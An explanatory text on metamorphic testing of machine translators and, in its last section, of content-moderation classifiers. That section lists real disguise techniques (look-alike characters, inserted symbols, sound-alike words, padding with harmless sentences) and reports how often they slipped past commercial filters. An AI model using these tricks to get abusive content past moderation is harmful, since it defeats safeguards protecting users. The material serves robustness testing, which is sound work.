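Pinjia He and colleagues tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator on English-to-Chinese translation. They took the ten latest CNN articles on politics and the ten latest on business, removed sentences longer than 35 words, and picked 100 sentences at random from each group. The sentences averaged just over 19 words. They then read every issue the program reported and decided together whether it contained a translation error.

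With dependency parses, the program found 64 erroneous issues in Google's translations and 70 in Bing's. He and colleagues give the accuracy as 69.5% and 70%, and dividing the one figure by the other shows how many issues the program must have reported:

| What the program compared | Google: erroneous issues among those reported | Bing: erroneous issues among those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Raw strings | 55 of 100 (55.0%) | 60 of 102 (58.8%) |
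| Constituency parses | 62 of 101 (61.3%) | 67 of 100 (67.0%) |
| Dependency parses | 64 of 92 (69.5%) | 70 of 100 (70.0%) |

Parsing clearly helped, as dependency parses turned up nine or ten more erroneous issues than raw strings for about the same amount of reading. The choice between dependency and constituency parses mattered less. On Google's translations, dependency parses turned up only two more erroneous issues, and most of the gain in accuracy came from nine fewer reports. On Bing's translations, the gap was three issues in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

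### What top-1 accuracy counts

The percentages in the table are "top-1 accuracy", which counts an issue as correct if the translation of either the original sentence or the highest-ranked altered sentence contains an error. Top-3 accuracy also counts errors in the translations of the second- and third-ranked altered sentences, so it cannot be lower. Top-3 accuracy was 73.9% for Google and 78% for Bing.

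This measure is generous in one respect, because the error does not have to be the reason the structures differed. If the translator correctly moved a clause in the altered sentence but mistranslated an unrelated word in the original, the issue counts as correct even though the program detected only the harmless move. Errors in translations of the original sentences were common. In the issues reported for Google, He and colleagues found 55 distinct errors in these translations, and 45 more that appeared only in the translation of the top-ranked altered sentence.

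The measure also leaves out whatever the program did not report. It reported 92 issues from 200 source sentences, so nobody read the other 108 original translations from Google or the altered sentences that ranked too low. The 64 erroneous issues therefore don't show how many sentences Google got wrong, and the 69.5% figure doesn't measure the share of errors that the method caught.

The 69.5% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the unread translations were wrong. If 20% of all translations contained an error, the program would be picking out bad ones very well, but if 70% did, a tester could do as well by choosing sentences at random.

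A later experiment suggests that this worry is justified. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* tests the dependency version on 1,200 news sentences, including He and colleagues' 200. Of the issues the program reported, 153 of 264 were correct for Google (58.0%) and 160 of 257 for Bing (62.3%). The program caught 102 of Google's faulty translations of original sentences, which the study puts at 12% of the total. That implies roughly 830 faulty translations among the 1,200 originals, or 69%, so on these figures choosing sentences at random would have found Google's errors at a higher rate than the program did. The comparison may be unfair, because the student annotators may have judged reported and unreported sentences by different standards. Still, anyone who reports the accuracy of a method like this should also have a random sample of unreported translations checked.

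### Five kinds of error

He et al. sorted the errors into five types. The counts below cover the original and top-ranked altered sentences in the reported issues, and one sentence can have several types of error.

| Type | Example | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-translation: something is missing | "Lying to Congress" became "lying". | 35 | 17 |
| Over-translation: something is repeated or added | "The investigators were right that the airplane itself was safe" became "The investigators thought that the airplane itself was safe". | 9 | 8 |
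| Incorrect modification: a modifier goes with the wrong word | "Prisoners of privilege" became "prisoners' privilege". | 4 | 2 |
| Word or phrase mistranslation | Universities that "admit" students became universities that concede a point. | 44 | 54 |
| Unclear logic: the parts are right but their connection is wrong | "I had a joke to tell and I wanted to finish it" became "I joked that I want to finish it". | 27 | 31 |

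Under-translation is particularly hard for a user to notice because the remaining sentence may still read well. For example, a translation that shortens "lying to Congress" to "lying" describes what is usually just bad behaviour instead of a crime. He and colleagues also describe a father who put the Zurich zoo's ticket rules through Google Translate. The German rules said that children up to 15 get in free on their birthday. The English translation left out the birthday, and the zoo refused his 14-year-old son free entry.

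The "prisoners" example shows how a one-word change can help with diagnosis. Google correctly translated the original sentence, "But even so, they remain bastions of privilege", but made an error when BERT replaced "bastions" with "prisoners". Pinjia He and colleagues suspect that the system had learned from its training data to treat the first noun in "A of B" as describing the second. Even if that explanation is wrong, the pair is useful because it shows a developer exactly which word triggered the error. However, very few people will ever need to translate "prisoners of privilege". Errors that occur only in altered sentences reveal a weakness in the translator, but users are more likely to encounter errors in the original sentences.

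### Raising and lowering the threshold

With a low threshold, the program reports smaller differences, so it reports more issues and more of them are false alarms. On Bing's translations, raising the threshold from 4 to 15 increased accuracy from the 70% in the table to 86%, with fewer reports. Changing the threshold had the most effect in the middle of the range and little effect at either end.

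He and colleagues recommend a low threshold when developers are testing intensively before a release and want to find as many errors as possible. They recommend a high threshold for routine monitoring, because the web supplies practically unlimited source sentences and a developer can ignore all but the largest differences and keep testing new text.

Besides removing weak evidence, a higher threshold can hide errors in short sentences, because the distance is not adjusted for length and a short sentence has few links to change. The "smart" translation has nine links and the "tall" one has seven. Both must have a root, so even if they shared no other type of link, their distance would be at most 8 + 6 = 14. At a threshold of 15, the program could never report that pair, however bad the translation was. A tester who cares about short texts, such as chat messages or signs, should choose a low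 threshold or divide the distance by the number of links.

The suggested threshold values also come from one language pair and the same 200 sentences that produced the accuracy figures. Someone testing English to German with a different parser would have to set the threshold again by reading a sample of pairs at various distances.

False alarms remain at any setting. He and colleagues trace them to odd altered sentences, such as the one with "on the fact", parser errors, and source sentences with several correct translations that differ in structure.

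### Old scores and missed errors

The scores measure the translators as they were in 2019. He and colleagues presented the work at a software engineering conference in July 2020, but they had released their results a year earlier and later noticed that some of the reported errors no longer occurred. Google has since added the translation capabilities of Gemini, its family of large language models, to Google Translate, as it announced in *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2025). Google says the change improves the handling of idioms, local expressions and slang. The 2019 experiment still illustrates the method, but its scores cannot be used to estimate how often today's systems fail.

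In *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023) applied the method to somewhat newer English-to-Chinese translations, collected on 28 February 2023, with mixed results. They made one altered version of each source sentence and removed the unsuitable ones by hand, which left 175 pairs out of a possible 600. The program flagged 41 of Google's pairs, and 16 of those reports were correct (39.0%). It flagged 11 of Bing's pairs, and 7 of those reports were correct (63.6%).

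These percentages are not comparable with the 2019 ones, because Xie and colleagues used a stricter definition. They counted a pair only if the translator had rendered the unchanged words inconsistently, so a flagged pair did not count just because the translation of the original sentence contained an unrelated error. They also labelled the pairs that the program had not flagged, and found that it had missed 17 of Google's 33 inconsistent pairs and 19 of Bing's 26.

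One missed pair began with a sentence about a "treasury secretary" who forced a company to warn buyers of substandard phones "rather than taking down listing". The altered version changed "treasury" to "interior". Google translated the last phrase as taking the product off the shelves in one version and as "delete the list" in the other, and it added "U.S." to the secretary's title in the first. The dependency distance was only 2, below the threshold, because the wrong translation had almost the same grammatical structure as the right one.

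An error that appears in both translations is even harder to find. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* gives an example from a film review: "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie." Google translated "affecting" with a word that means "influencing" instead of "moving". Replacing "scene" with "moment" produced a translation with the same structure, so the program reported no error. When the researchers deleted "similarly", Google translated "affecting" correctly.

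## Other ways to compare translations, and repairing the ones that fail

Deleting "similarly" from the film review exposed an error that replacing "scene" had missed. The errors a tester finds therefore depend on what the tester changes in a sentence, and also on what the program compares afterwards. Researchers have built several alternatives to structure-invariant testing. Some keep a phrase or the core of a sentence fixed, and one translates the text into another language and back to check whether the meaning stays the same.

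Two useful measures of these methods are precision, the share of a method's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real problems it reports. The papers use different criteria for a correct report, so their figures are comparable only where one team scored several methods by the same rule.

### The same phrase alone and in its sentence

A noun phrase should usually have the same translation whether it stands alone or inside a sentence. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) presents Purity, a program that uses this relation to test translation software. (Programmers call an expression referentially transparent if replacing it with its value doesn't change the program's result.) Bing translated "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese that means "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie", but it translated "a movie based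 on Bad Blood" correctly on its own.

Purity uses a parser to find the noun phrases in each source sentence. It drops those with more than ten words or with fewer than three words that carry meaning, and pairs each remaining phrase with the full sentence and with any longer noun phrase that contains it. After translating both members of a pair, it computes:

distance = number of words in the phrase's translation that are missing from the longer text's translation

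For Chinese, Purity counts characters instead of words. In one example, the distance for the phrase "chummy bilateral talks" is 2, because the two characters for "chummy" are missing from the translation of the longer text. Purity reports a pair if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Purity counts in only one direction because the longer text's translation naturally contains extra words. It therefore can't detect something the translator added to that translation, unless the longer text is also the shorter member of another pair.

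He and colleagues ran Purity on the 200 news sentences from their earlier experiment. With a threshold of 0, 154 of the 194 pairs it reported for Google contained a translation error (79% precision), as did 177 of the 226 for Bing (78%). With a threshold of 2, 115 of 122 reports for the two translators together were correct. When they reran structure-invariant testing on the same sentences, 67 of 103 reports for Google and 68 of 102 for Bing were correct.

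Most of Purity's false alarms came from phrases with two good translations, such as "parts" in "other parts of the world". A few came from parser errors. In a sentence about car manufacturing "by foreign makers thanks to lower manufacturing costs", the parser picked out "foreign makers thanks" as a noun phrase, and Google translated "thanks" as an expression of gratitude.

Chinese is also an easy target language for this method, because its nouns and adjectives don't change form. In Russian, "new car" is "новая машина" when it stands alone, but "новую машину" after "bought". A program that compared exact word forms would count both words as missing from a correct translation. A tester working with such a language should first reduce every word to its dictionary form.

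The same relation works well for technical terms, which often need one fixed translation throughout a document. In a contract, "consideration" is what one party gives in return for the other's promise. If a translator translates it in that sense in one clause and as "thoughtfulness" in another, the tester has found an error without a reference translation. With a glossary, the tester could also catch a term that the translator gets wrong every time.

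He and colleagues compared Purity with structure-invariant testing and with TransRepair, a word-replacement method described below. Only 14 faulty translations were found by all three methods. Purity alone found another 207, structure-invariant testing alone found 155 and TransRepair alone found 88. A tester with time to read more reports will therefore probably gain more from adding another method than from lowering the first method's threshold.

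### Adding and removing parts of a sentence

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance*, compare the translation of a simple sentence with the translations of longer versions of it. Their program, CIT, removes a sentence's adjuncts (optional parts such as "therefore" or "in the market") and then puts one back. The longer version's translation should preserve the grammatical structure of the shorter one's, so CIT parses both and checks that every path through the shorter translation's constituency tree also exists in the longer one's.

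From 600 source sentences, CIT found 2,212 translation errors in Bing, 1,910 in Google and 1,590 in Youdao, with a precision of about 77%. By the time Ji and colleagues submitted their paper, Bing had fixed 32.0% of the errors they had reported, Google 15.4% and Youdao 14.3%.

CIT doesn't treat extra paths in the longer translation as errors, so it can fail to detect words missing from the shorter one. For example, Bing left out "assorted" when translating "The small assorted sesame is easier to sell in the market", but translated the word when "Therefore," was added to the front. CIT reported nothing because every path in the first translation also existed in the second.

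*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* describes the opposite procedure, which removes parts of the sentence. The program parses the source sentence to find its core (the subject, the verb and any object or complement) and deletes the rest piece by piece. The researchers examined the parses of 1,000 news sentences and made a table of grammatical links that determines what the program may delete. For example, it may delete "similarly" alone, but it has to treat "a little later" as a unit. The table even lets it delete "not", which reverses the meaning of the sentence. But the other words should mostly keep their translations, and the program, like Purity, only counts words in the shorter translation that are missing from the longer one.

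On 1,200 news sentences, pruning found 5,073 faulty translations by Google and 5,100 by Bing. Its precision was 64.5% for Google and 65.4% for Bing. It found an average of 74% of the faulty translations of original sentences, whereas structure-invariant testing found 12% of Google's.

The problem of chance from the last section applies here too. If about 69% of Google's translations of the original sentences were faulty, then at least 69% of randomly chosen pairs containing an original would include an error, so a precision of 64.5% is no better than random selection. The high recall is also less impressive because the method reports so much. With a threshold of 6, precision rose to 80.9% for Google and 84.3% for Bing, which is better evidence that large distances indicate bad translations.

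### Translating back again

People who can't read the target language often check a translation by translating it back. *SemMT* automates this check for sentences that describe patterns of text. It translates an English sentence into Chinese and back, then converts the original and the result into regular expressions, formulas that specify a set of strings. If the two expressions are too different, it reports a possible mistranslation.

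Suppose the original is "a line with at least three digits" and it comes back as "a line with exactly three digits". The sentences look similar, but only the first covers a line with five digits. Comparing the expressions reveals this difference, while counting shared words would understate it.

Few sentences describe string patterns, so the method has a narrow use. Back-translation is also unreliable more generally, because a mismatch may come from an error in the return translation, and errors in the two directions may cancel out. For example, if a translator renders "free" in "free tickets" with the Chinese word for "at liberty", that word can come back as "free", so the English matches although the Chinese is wrong.

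### Swapping a word and scoring the rest

In July 2019 Google translated "Men do good research in computer science" into a Chinese sentence meaning that men do very good research. With "women" in place of "men", the meaning changed to women doing a lot of research. *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair to introduce TransRepair, a program that finds such inconsistencies and tries to remove them.

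TransRepair replaces one noun, adjective or number with a word that appears in similar contexts, such as "girls" for "boys" or "six" for "five". The two words need not be synonyms, because the program only checks that the rest of the translation stays the same. It accepts a pair of words if their cosine similarity is above 0.9 in two separate sets of embeddings, which yielded 131,933 pairs. A parser then discards any altered sentence in which the new word has a different part of speech from the old one.

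The program made 21,960 altered sentences from 2,001 news sentences, and the parser check removed 17,268 of them. Sun and colleagues read a sample of 400 of the remaining sentences and found 397 usable. One of the three unusable sentences described a man with a big heart as "a sort spirit" because the program had replaced "kind" with "sort".

The program can't reliably tell which part of a translation belongs to the replaced word. It therefore finds the places where the two translations differ, tries deleting one of them from each, scores what remains, and keeps the best score. One of its four scoring methods uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order:

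score = length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer text

The translation about men has 17 characters and the one about women has 16. They share 13 in the same order. The characters they don't share are the words for "men" and "women", two characters each, and those that distinguish "very good" from "a lot of". Deleting "men" and "women" leaves texts of 15 and 14 characters, so the score is 13/15, or 0.87. No other deletion gives a higher score. The score would have been 1 if the translations had differed only in the words for "men" and "women". TransRepair reports the pair because 0.87 is below this scoring method's threshold of 0.963.

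Sun and colleagues set the thresholds using 100 pairs of translations they had labelled by hand, then checked them on 298 others. Precision was 77% to 81% for Google, depending on the scoring method, and 88% to 91% for a translator they had trained themselves. They counted a report as correct if the two translations were inconsistent, even if neither contained a mistake. They judged 36% of Google's pairs and 47% of the other translator's to be inconsistent.

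TransRepair's successor, CAT, also replaces one word and scores the rest of the translation, but it uses a language model to judge whether the two words are similar in that sentence, instead of relying on a fixed list that treats "kind" and "sort" as interchangeable everywhere. In tests on Google Translate and a research translator, CAT found 129% more inconsistencies than TransRepair.

### Comparing linked words

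CAT still gives one score to everything outside the replaced word, which causes trouble when a translator moves a phrase. Xie and colleagues give the example of "The app will be released next Sunday when everything is ready" and a second version with "year" in place of "Sunday". Google translated them as follows:

- 该应用程序将于下周日一切准备就绪后发布。
- 当一切准备就绪后，该应用程序将于明年发布。

Both translations are correct, but the second puts the clause about everything being ready at the beginning instead of the middle. CAT scored the pair's similarity at 37.8%, below its threshold, and reported a violation.

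Xie and colleagues avoid this false alarm by splitting the four texts (two English sentences and their translations) into small groups of linked words, called word closures. Some links join an unchanged English word to the same word in the other English sentence. Others join an English word to its translation, and a tool called a word aligner finds these using a multilingual language model. To form a closure, the program starts with one word, adds every word linked to it, then adds every word linked to those, and continues until it finds no new words.

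For the app sentences, the program builds 11 closures. It skips those whose translations contain only grammatical words such as "the" and "will", and compares the translations inside four others. Working through the sentences by hand gives these four:

| English word in both sentences | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| app | 应用程序 | 应用程序 |
| released | 发布 | 发布 |
| everything | 一切 | 一切 |
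| ready | 准备就绪 | 准备就绪 |

Each pair matches exactly, so the program reports no violation. Word position doesn't affect the comparison. "Next" isn't in the table because "next year" is a single word in Chinese, 明年, which links "next" to the word the tester changed. The program doesn't compare changed words here because their translations may legitimately differ.

A closure can also contain several words from one text. In one pair of sentences, Bing translated "maintenance costs" as two Chinese words in one version and as a single compound in the other. A word-by-word comparison would have trouble matching two words with one, but the links put all three in the same closure, so the program correctly judged the two translations similar. Bing also made a real error in this pair, translating "policies" in "Most policies would offer the maintenance costs" as insurance policies in one version and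 government policies in the other. The program found this contradiction because "policies" had its own closure.

Word aligners miss many links, so Xie and colleagues added two rules to restore some of them. The first rule gives an unlinked word the same link as a linked word in the same short phrase. This helps with "January", which has two parts in Chinese, because the aligner had linked only the first part. The second rule applies when a word occurs once in each translation but its links differ, and it gives the word both sets of links in both translations.

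The program collects the words in both translations that still have no partner, pairs the most similar ones, and reports any that remain. In the last section's sentence about the treasury secretary, this step catches the extra "U.S.", while an ordinary closure catches the inconsistent translation of "taking down listing".

The program checks whether two translations within a closure mean the same thing by using a synonym dictionary and comparing BERT embeddings. It accepts the pair if either method finds them similar. This prevents many false alarms caused by harmless changes of wording. Such changes accounted for 72.5% of CAT's false alarms and 88.2% of Purity's on Google's English-to-Chinese translations.

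Xie and colleagues kept each earlier method's altered sentences and replaced only its way of comparing outputs. The table totals their English-to-Chinese results for Google, Bing and Youdao. Here a false alarm is a reported pair in which the annotators found no violation of the relation.

| Method that made the altered sentences | False alarms with its own comparison | False alarms with word closures | Violations missed by its own comparison | Violations missed by word closures |
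|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | 77 | 55 | 46 | 15 |
| CAT | 148 | 92 | 88 | 46 |
| Purity | 209 | 108 | 38 | 48 |
| CIT | 123 | 158 | 127 | 49 |

Closures reduced false alarms for three of the four methods. With CIT's sentences, they produced more false alarms but missed far fewer violations, probably because they check every word, while CIT checks only grammatical structure. With Purity's sentences, they halved the false alarms but missed slightly more violations. For Chinese-to-English translation, closures produced fewer false alarms than each of the four methods.

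The headline result is an average increase of 29.9 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The increase, in percentage points, is an average over 30 comparisons, which cover five ways of altering sentences, three translators and two directions of translation. Six of the 30 are against the comparison used in pathological invariance, which reports a violation only if two sentences with different meanings get the same translation. That comparison found nothing, so its F1 was 0 and the increase over it was very large. Without those six, the average gain is still large, at 20.0 points, but between 28% and 44% of the reports from word closures were false alarms. Xie and colleagues also chose the similarity thresholds on the same sentences, though they gave the older methods a similar advantage.

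Most of the remaining mistakes come from the aligner and the similarity scores. "In the eyes of many" and "seen by many" mean nearly the same thing but scored only 0.64, which caused a false alarm. The Chinese words for "mink" and "mink fur" scored 0.80, so the program missed a real difference.

Closures help more when the output is Chinese. Comparing linked words one at a time instead of grouping them into closures lowered F1 by 12 to 22 points for English-to-Chinese translation and by 3 to 6 points for Chinese-to-English. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program may split the same expression differently in two sentences. For English output, the simpler comparison may be good enough.

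The method also makes reports quicker to read because it marks the suspect words. In the pairs that both CAT and the closures correctly reported from Google's English-to-Chinese output, the closures marked 123 words, of which 104 were at fault, while CAT marked 309, of which 76 were at fault. In a separate trial, people took 434 seconds to label the English-to-Chinese reports from closures and 786 seconds to label those from the older methods, but they made more errors with the closures (24, compared with 19).

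### Repairing a translation by agreement

A developer can correct a translator by training it further on corrected versions of its mistakes. Pinjia He and colleagues tried this with their own English-to-Chinese model. They used Purity to find 42 faulty translations, wrote correct ones, and trained the model further on those 42 pairs. It then translated 40 of them correctly. Its BLEU score on other text hardly changed, so the training did no obvious harm. But the model could have memorised the 42 answers, so the result doesn't show that it would do better on similar sentences.

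Someone who uses Google Translate can't retrain it. TransRepair instead edits an individual translation after the translator has produced it:

1. The program makes up to 16 variants of the sentence by swapping one word in each, and has the translator translate them all.
2. It compares every translation with all the others, including the original one, and ranks them by average similarity.
3. If the original translation comes first, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise it takes the highest-ranked variant.
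4. A word aligner finds the swapped word in the variant's translation, and the program replaces it with the translation of the original word.
5. If a number has turned into an ordinary word, or the grammar has changed, the program rejects the result and tries the next variant.

This turned "a lot of research" into "very good research" in a sentence about female students. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that ranks the translations by the probability the translator assigns to them, but it needs those probabilities, which Google doesn't normally show.

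By TransRepair's own consistency scores, ranking by agreement repaired about 28% of Google's inconsistencies and 19% of the research translator's, while ranking by probability repaired 30% of the research translator's. The program often finds no acceptable repair. In the human check on Google, it changed 39 of the 113 pairs it had flagged, and 33 of those 39 became more consistent.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the repairs made the translations better. For the 39 original sentences, which are the ones a user would have asked for, 10 translations improved, 6 got worse and 23 stayed about as good as before. Across all the repairs they checked, including those to altered sentences and those ranked by probability, 27% of translations improved and 8% got worse. They explain that the program occasionally sacrifices quality for consistency.

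### When agreement spreads an error

Choosing the wording found in most variants repairs an error when the error depends on the swapped word. If "female students" leads to "a lot of research" but most other groups of people lead to "very good research", the repair uses "very good research".

When a mistranslation is caused by a word that all the variants share, their translations are likely to contain the same mistake. In the film review, Google mistranslated "affecting" in the same way whether CAT replaced "comes" with "occurs" or "movie" with "film". The translations agreed, so CAT reported nothing. If one variant had been translated with the right word, CAT might have detected the inconsistency, but a repair based on agreement would have favoured the wrong word.

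The result depends sharply on the error rate. Suppose a translator has one right and one wrong way to render a phrase, and it chooses independently for each of 17 sentences (the original and 16 variants). If it chooses the wrong one 30% of the time, most of the 17 translations will be wrong in only 4% of cases, but at an error rate of 70% this rises to 96%. Real variants are also far from independent, since they differ by a single word, so 17 translations that agree may be hardly more convincing than one.

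Agreement among the variants' translations can also damage a correct translation when the swapped word should change the words around it. The French for "The queen arrived late" is "La reine est arrivée en retard". If most of the variants are about kings and princes, their translations will agree on "Le … est arrivé en retard". Putting "reine" into that gap gives the wrong article and the wrong verb form. The sentence keeps its overall structure, so the grammar check may not catch the mistake. Sun and colleagues tested only translation into Chinese, where this problem doesn't arise.

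Before applying such repairs automatically, a developer should have people compare a sample of translations from before and after the repair. Consistency scores alone can't show whether the translations got better, because they also improve when a repair changes a correct translation to match a wrong one.

### Translators built on language models

The experiments described so far mostly tested translation services between 2019 and early 2023, and all of those whose published scores appear here used English and Chinese. There is little evidence yet about translators built on large language models. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool for metamorphic testing of language models and calls such testing "unexpectedly underexplored". The tool includes 36 of the 191 relations its developers collected. Cho and colleagues tested language models on four tasks, none of which was translation, although their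 bibliography includes many of the translation methods above. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues list hallucination, fairness, robustness, code, dialogue and autonomous agents among the main subjects of research, but not translation.

Tests on current systems are therefore needed to show which of these failures persist. A language model may well avoid "Holmes' blood becomes bad" and still translate "policies" in two ways.

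The methods need adjusting for language models, whose output can vary even when the input doesn't. A tester should also translate the unchanged source sentences twice and apply the same comparison. If the program flags 12% of those repeats and 15% of the altered pairs, the alterations account for only about 3 percentage points, and most of the reports would have appeared without them. Word closures should flag fewer repeats because they allow for synonyms, but their thresholds were set for older translators, and a tester would have to set them again.

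### Choosing a method

The advice on languages in this table is partly an inference from how each method works, since the experiments covered so few.

| Method | Suitable languages | Tools needed | Errors it is good at finding | Inspection budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | Any target language with a good parser | Target-language parser | Missing or misplaced parts after a one-word change | Small, with at most one report per source sentence |
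| Purity | Target languages whose words rarely change form | Source-language parser | Wrong or missing words in noun phrases, including technical terms | Small with a threshold of 2, moderate with 0 |
| CIT | Any target language with a good parser | Tool for removing adjuncts, target-language parser | Grammar that breaks when a sentence gets longer | Large |
| Syntactic tree pruning | Target languages whose words rarely change form | Source-language parser | Errors in long sentences that disappear in shorter ones | Large with a low threshold, moderate with 6 |
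| SemMT | Pairs with good translation in both directions | Converter from sentences to regular expressions | Changed quantities or conditions in descriptions of text patterns | Moderate, and the first reader needs only the source language |
| TransRepair or CAT | Target languages in which a swapped word rarely affects its neighbours | Source-language parser or language model, plus a word aligner for repairs | Inconsistent treatment of numbers or groups of people | Moderate |
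| Word closures | Most useful for target languages without spaces between words | Word aligner, target-language parser, synonym dictionary | Words with the wrong sense, and missing or added words | Small to moderate, because the report marks the suspect words |

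## Testing a moderation system with disguised text

A moderation system usually returns a label, so a program can easily compare two outputs without the parsers or word aligners needed for translations. Creating the follow-up inputs is harder, because they should resemble what people really post to get past a filter, and readers must still be able to understand them. The MTTM moderation tests take their perturbations from real messages. Wang and colleagues used them to test services from Google, Baidu and Huawei.

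### Disguises in real messages

Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 messages from four public collections: English tweets, English text messages, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive posts from the Chinese internet. Human annotators decided whether each message was toxic (abusive, pornographic or a malicious advertisement) and whether its writer had altered it to get past a filter. They found 1,476 toxic messages, 121 of them disguised.

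That is about 8% of the toxic messages, but it doesn't show how common disguise is on any particular site, because the compilers of these collections had searched for hate speech and spam. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, found much higher figures in discussions of romance games. Of the distinct toxic expressions their model identified, 39.89% on the Chinese site Weibo and 22.77% on Reddit used slang, abbreviation or substitution. However, they counted expressions instead of messages, and people often use slang without meaning to hide anything. They also left out deleted posts, which would make disguise look more common than it is if moderators delete plain insults more often than disguised ones.

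From the 121 messages, Wang and colleagues derived eleven invariance relations, which the table illustrates with harmless words.

| Level | Disguise | Example | Share of the 121 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Replace a character with a look-alike | "Hello" becomes "Hel1o" | 12.3% |
| Character | Split a character into look-alike parts | "Window" becomes "VVindow" | 5.0% |
| Character | Merge two characters into a look-alike | "Earn" becomes "Eam" | 0.8% |
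| Character | Insert extra characters | "Hello" becomes "H*ello" | 13.2% |
| Character | Mask a character | "Hello" becomes "H*llo" | 7.4% |
| Character | Swap neighbouring characters | "Weather" becomes "Waether" | 4.1% |
| Word | Switch to another language | "Hello" becomes "Hola" | 14.9% |
| Word | Use a word that sounds similar | "Night" becomes "Nite" | 36.4% |
| Word | Abbreviate | "As soon as possible" becomes "ASAP" | 15.7% |
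| Word | Put a space inside a word | "Hello" becomes "Hel lo" | 6.6% |
| Sentence | Surround the text with harmless sentences | An advertisement appears in the middle of a sports report | 2.5% |

The shares add up to almost 119%, presumably because some writers combined disguises. There is little evidence for some of the relations, since a share of 0.8% is a single message. By comparison, 44 messages used words that sound similar.

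### Making and checking the test cases

MTTM disguises only the words most likely to matter to a filter. For each collection, it selects the 20 words with the highest TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in the collection but rare in ordinary text. It then disguises all of those words that appear in a message. The sentence-level relation needs no target words because the program adds a harmless sentence before or after the toxic one.

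The length of the word list, here 20, affects the results. When Wang and colleagues tried lists of 10 to 50 words, longer lists exposed more errors, though the rate levelled off above about 40 words. Disguising only half of the target words in each message exposed far fewer errors. A report should therefore state which disguises the tester used and how heavily they disguised each text.

Two raters then checked 1,100 disguised texts, 100 for each relation. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each text was toxic and that a real user might disguise it this way. The averages were 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. When judging toxicity, the raters saw each text without its original, in shuffled order. Agreement between the raters, corrected for chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

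An average of 4.51 is reassuring overall, but it would be about the same if 12% of the scores were 1 and the rest were 5. Wang and colleagues don't give separate averages for the eleven relations, and some are riskier than others. Most readers know "ASAP", but the program abbreviates English target words by keeping only their first letters, and few readers could recover "weather" from "w". It also finds similar-sounding words by comparing pronunciations, which could turn "night" into "knight" instead of "nite".

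### What the services missed

For each system, Wang and colleagues first submitted the original texts and kept only those that it flagged. They then submitted the disguised versions and calculated:

error finding rate = misclassified test cases / generated test cases × 100%

The next table shows some of the rates for abusive posts, in per cent. The academic model is HateXplain, a version of BERT trained to detect abuse.

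| Disguise | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 19.4 | 28.0 | 75.9 | 91.2 |
| Inserted symbols | 57.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 88.9 |
| Inserted letters | 72.7 | 12.1 | 56.2 | 88.9 |
| Masked characters | 50.8 | 19.8 | 50.3 | 88.9 |
| Similar-sounding words | 73.4 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| Abbreviations | 83.9 | 22.7 | 63.4 | 88.9 |
| Spaces inside words | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
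| Harmless sentences added | 41.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Google's Perspective service and the academic model received English posts, while Baidu's and Huawei's services received Chinese ones, so the table doesn't show that Baidu's filter was better than Google's. The rates describe the services as they were when the paper appeared in early 2023, and Google is now closing Perspective.

Wang and colleagues summarise the commercial results by each company's highest rate across all kinds of content: 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei and 51% for Baidu, though their table has 52.2% for Baidu. All three rates come from abbreviations, the disguise that seems most likely to make a word unreadable, so they are poor figures to quote on their own.

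An average over the relations would be more informative, but it depends on how the tester weights them. For Google's abuse test, the plain average of the eleven relations is about 50%, with the results for the two kinds of inserted character averaged first. Weighting each relation by its share of the 121 real messages raises the average to 61%, mainly because similar-sounding words are common and often got past the filter. The weighted average is closer to what a site might face, although the shares come from a mixture of English and Chinese messages.

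Some relations exposed almost no errors. Merging two characters exposed none in any system, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their table of results. This may be weak evidence that the systems are robust, because the program can merge characters only in words that contain a suitable pair, such as "rn", and a text it leaves unchanged can't reveal a weakness. A report should therefore also give the number of texts that each relation altered.

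### Text normalisation

Baidu's and Huawei's filters caught all the words with spaces inside them and almost all those with inserted symbols, while the academic model missed more than 85% of each. The likely reason is text normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the classifier processes it. Wang and colleagues cite a Baidu patent that describes removing characters such as asterisks and percent signs and converting decorative characters to ordinary ones.

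Normalisation would also explain why the services handled some disguises better than similar-looking ones. Deleting the asterisk restores the word in "H*ello", where the symbol was inserted, but leaves "Hllo" in "H*llo", where it masks a letter. Baidu's error finding rate was 0.0% for inserted symbols and 19.8% for masked characters. Inserted letters are harder to clean up than inserted symbols, because finding the extra letter requires knowing the intended word.

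*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which concerns the detection of AI-written text, describes a typical sequence of steps:

1. A table replaces letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble, such as the Greek "ο" with "o".
2. The program converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain keyboard characters.
3. It separates accented letters into a letter and an accent and drops the accent, so "é" becomes "e".
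4. It deletes invisible characters.
5. It reduces repeated spaces to a single space.

The first step needs a table because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats the Greek and Latin letters as unrelated even though they look identical. The whole sequence takes very little computation and always gives the same result for the same text.

Normalisation can also destroy information. Dropping accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and a program that changes digits back into letters could garble a price or a telephone number. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) therefore protect numbers and web addresses in their normaliser for a Polish moderation model.

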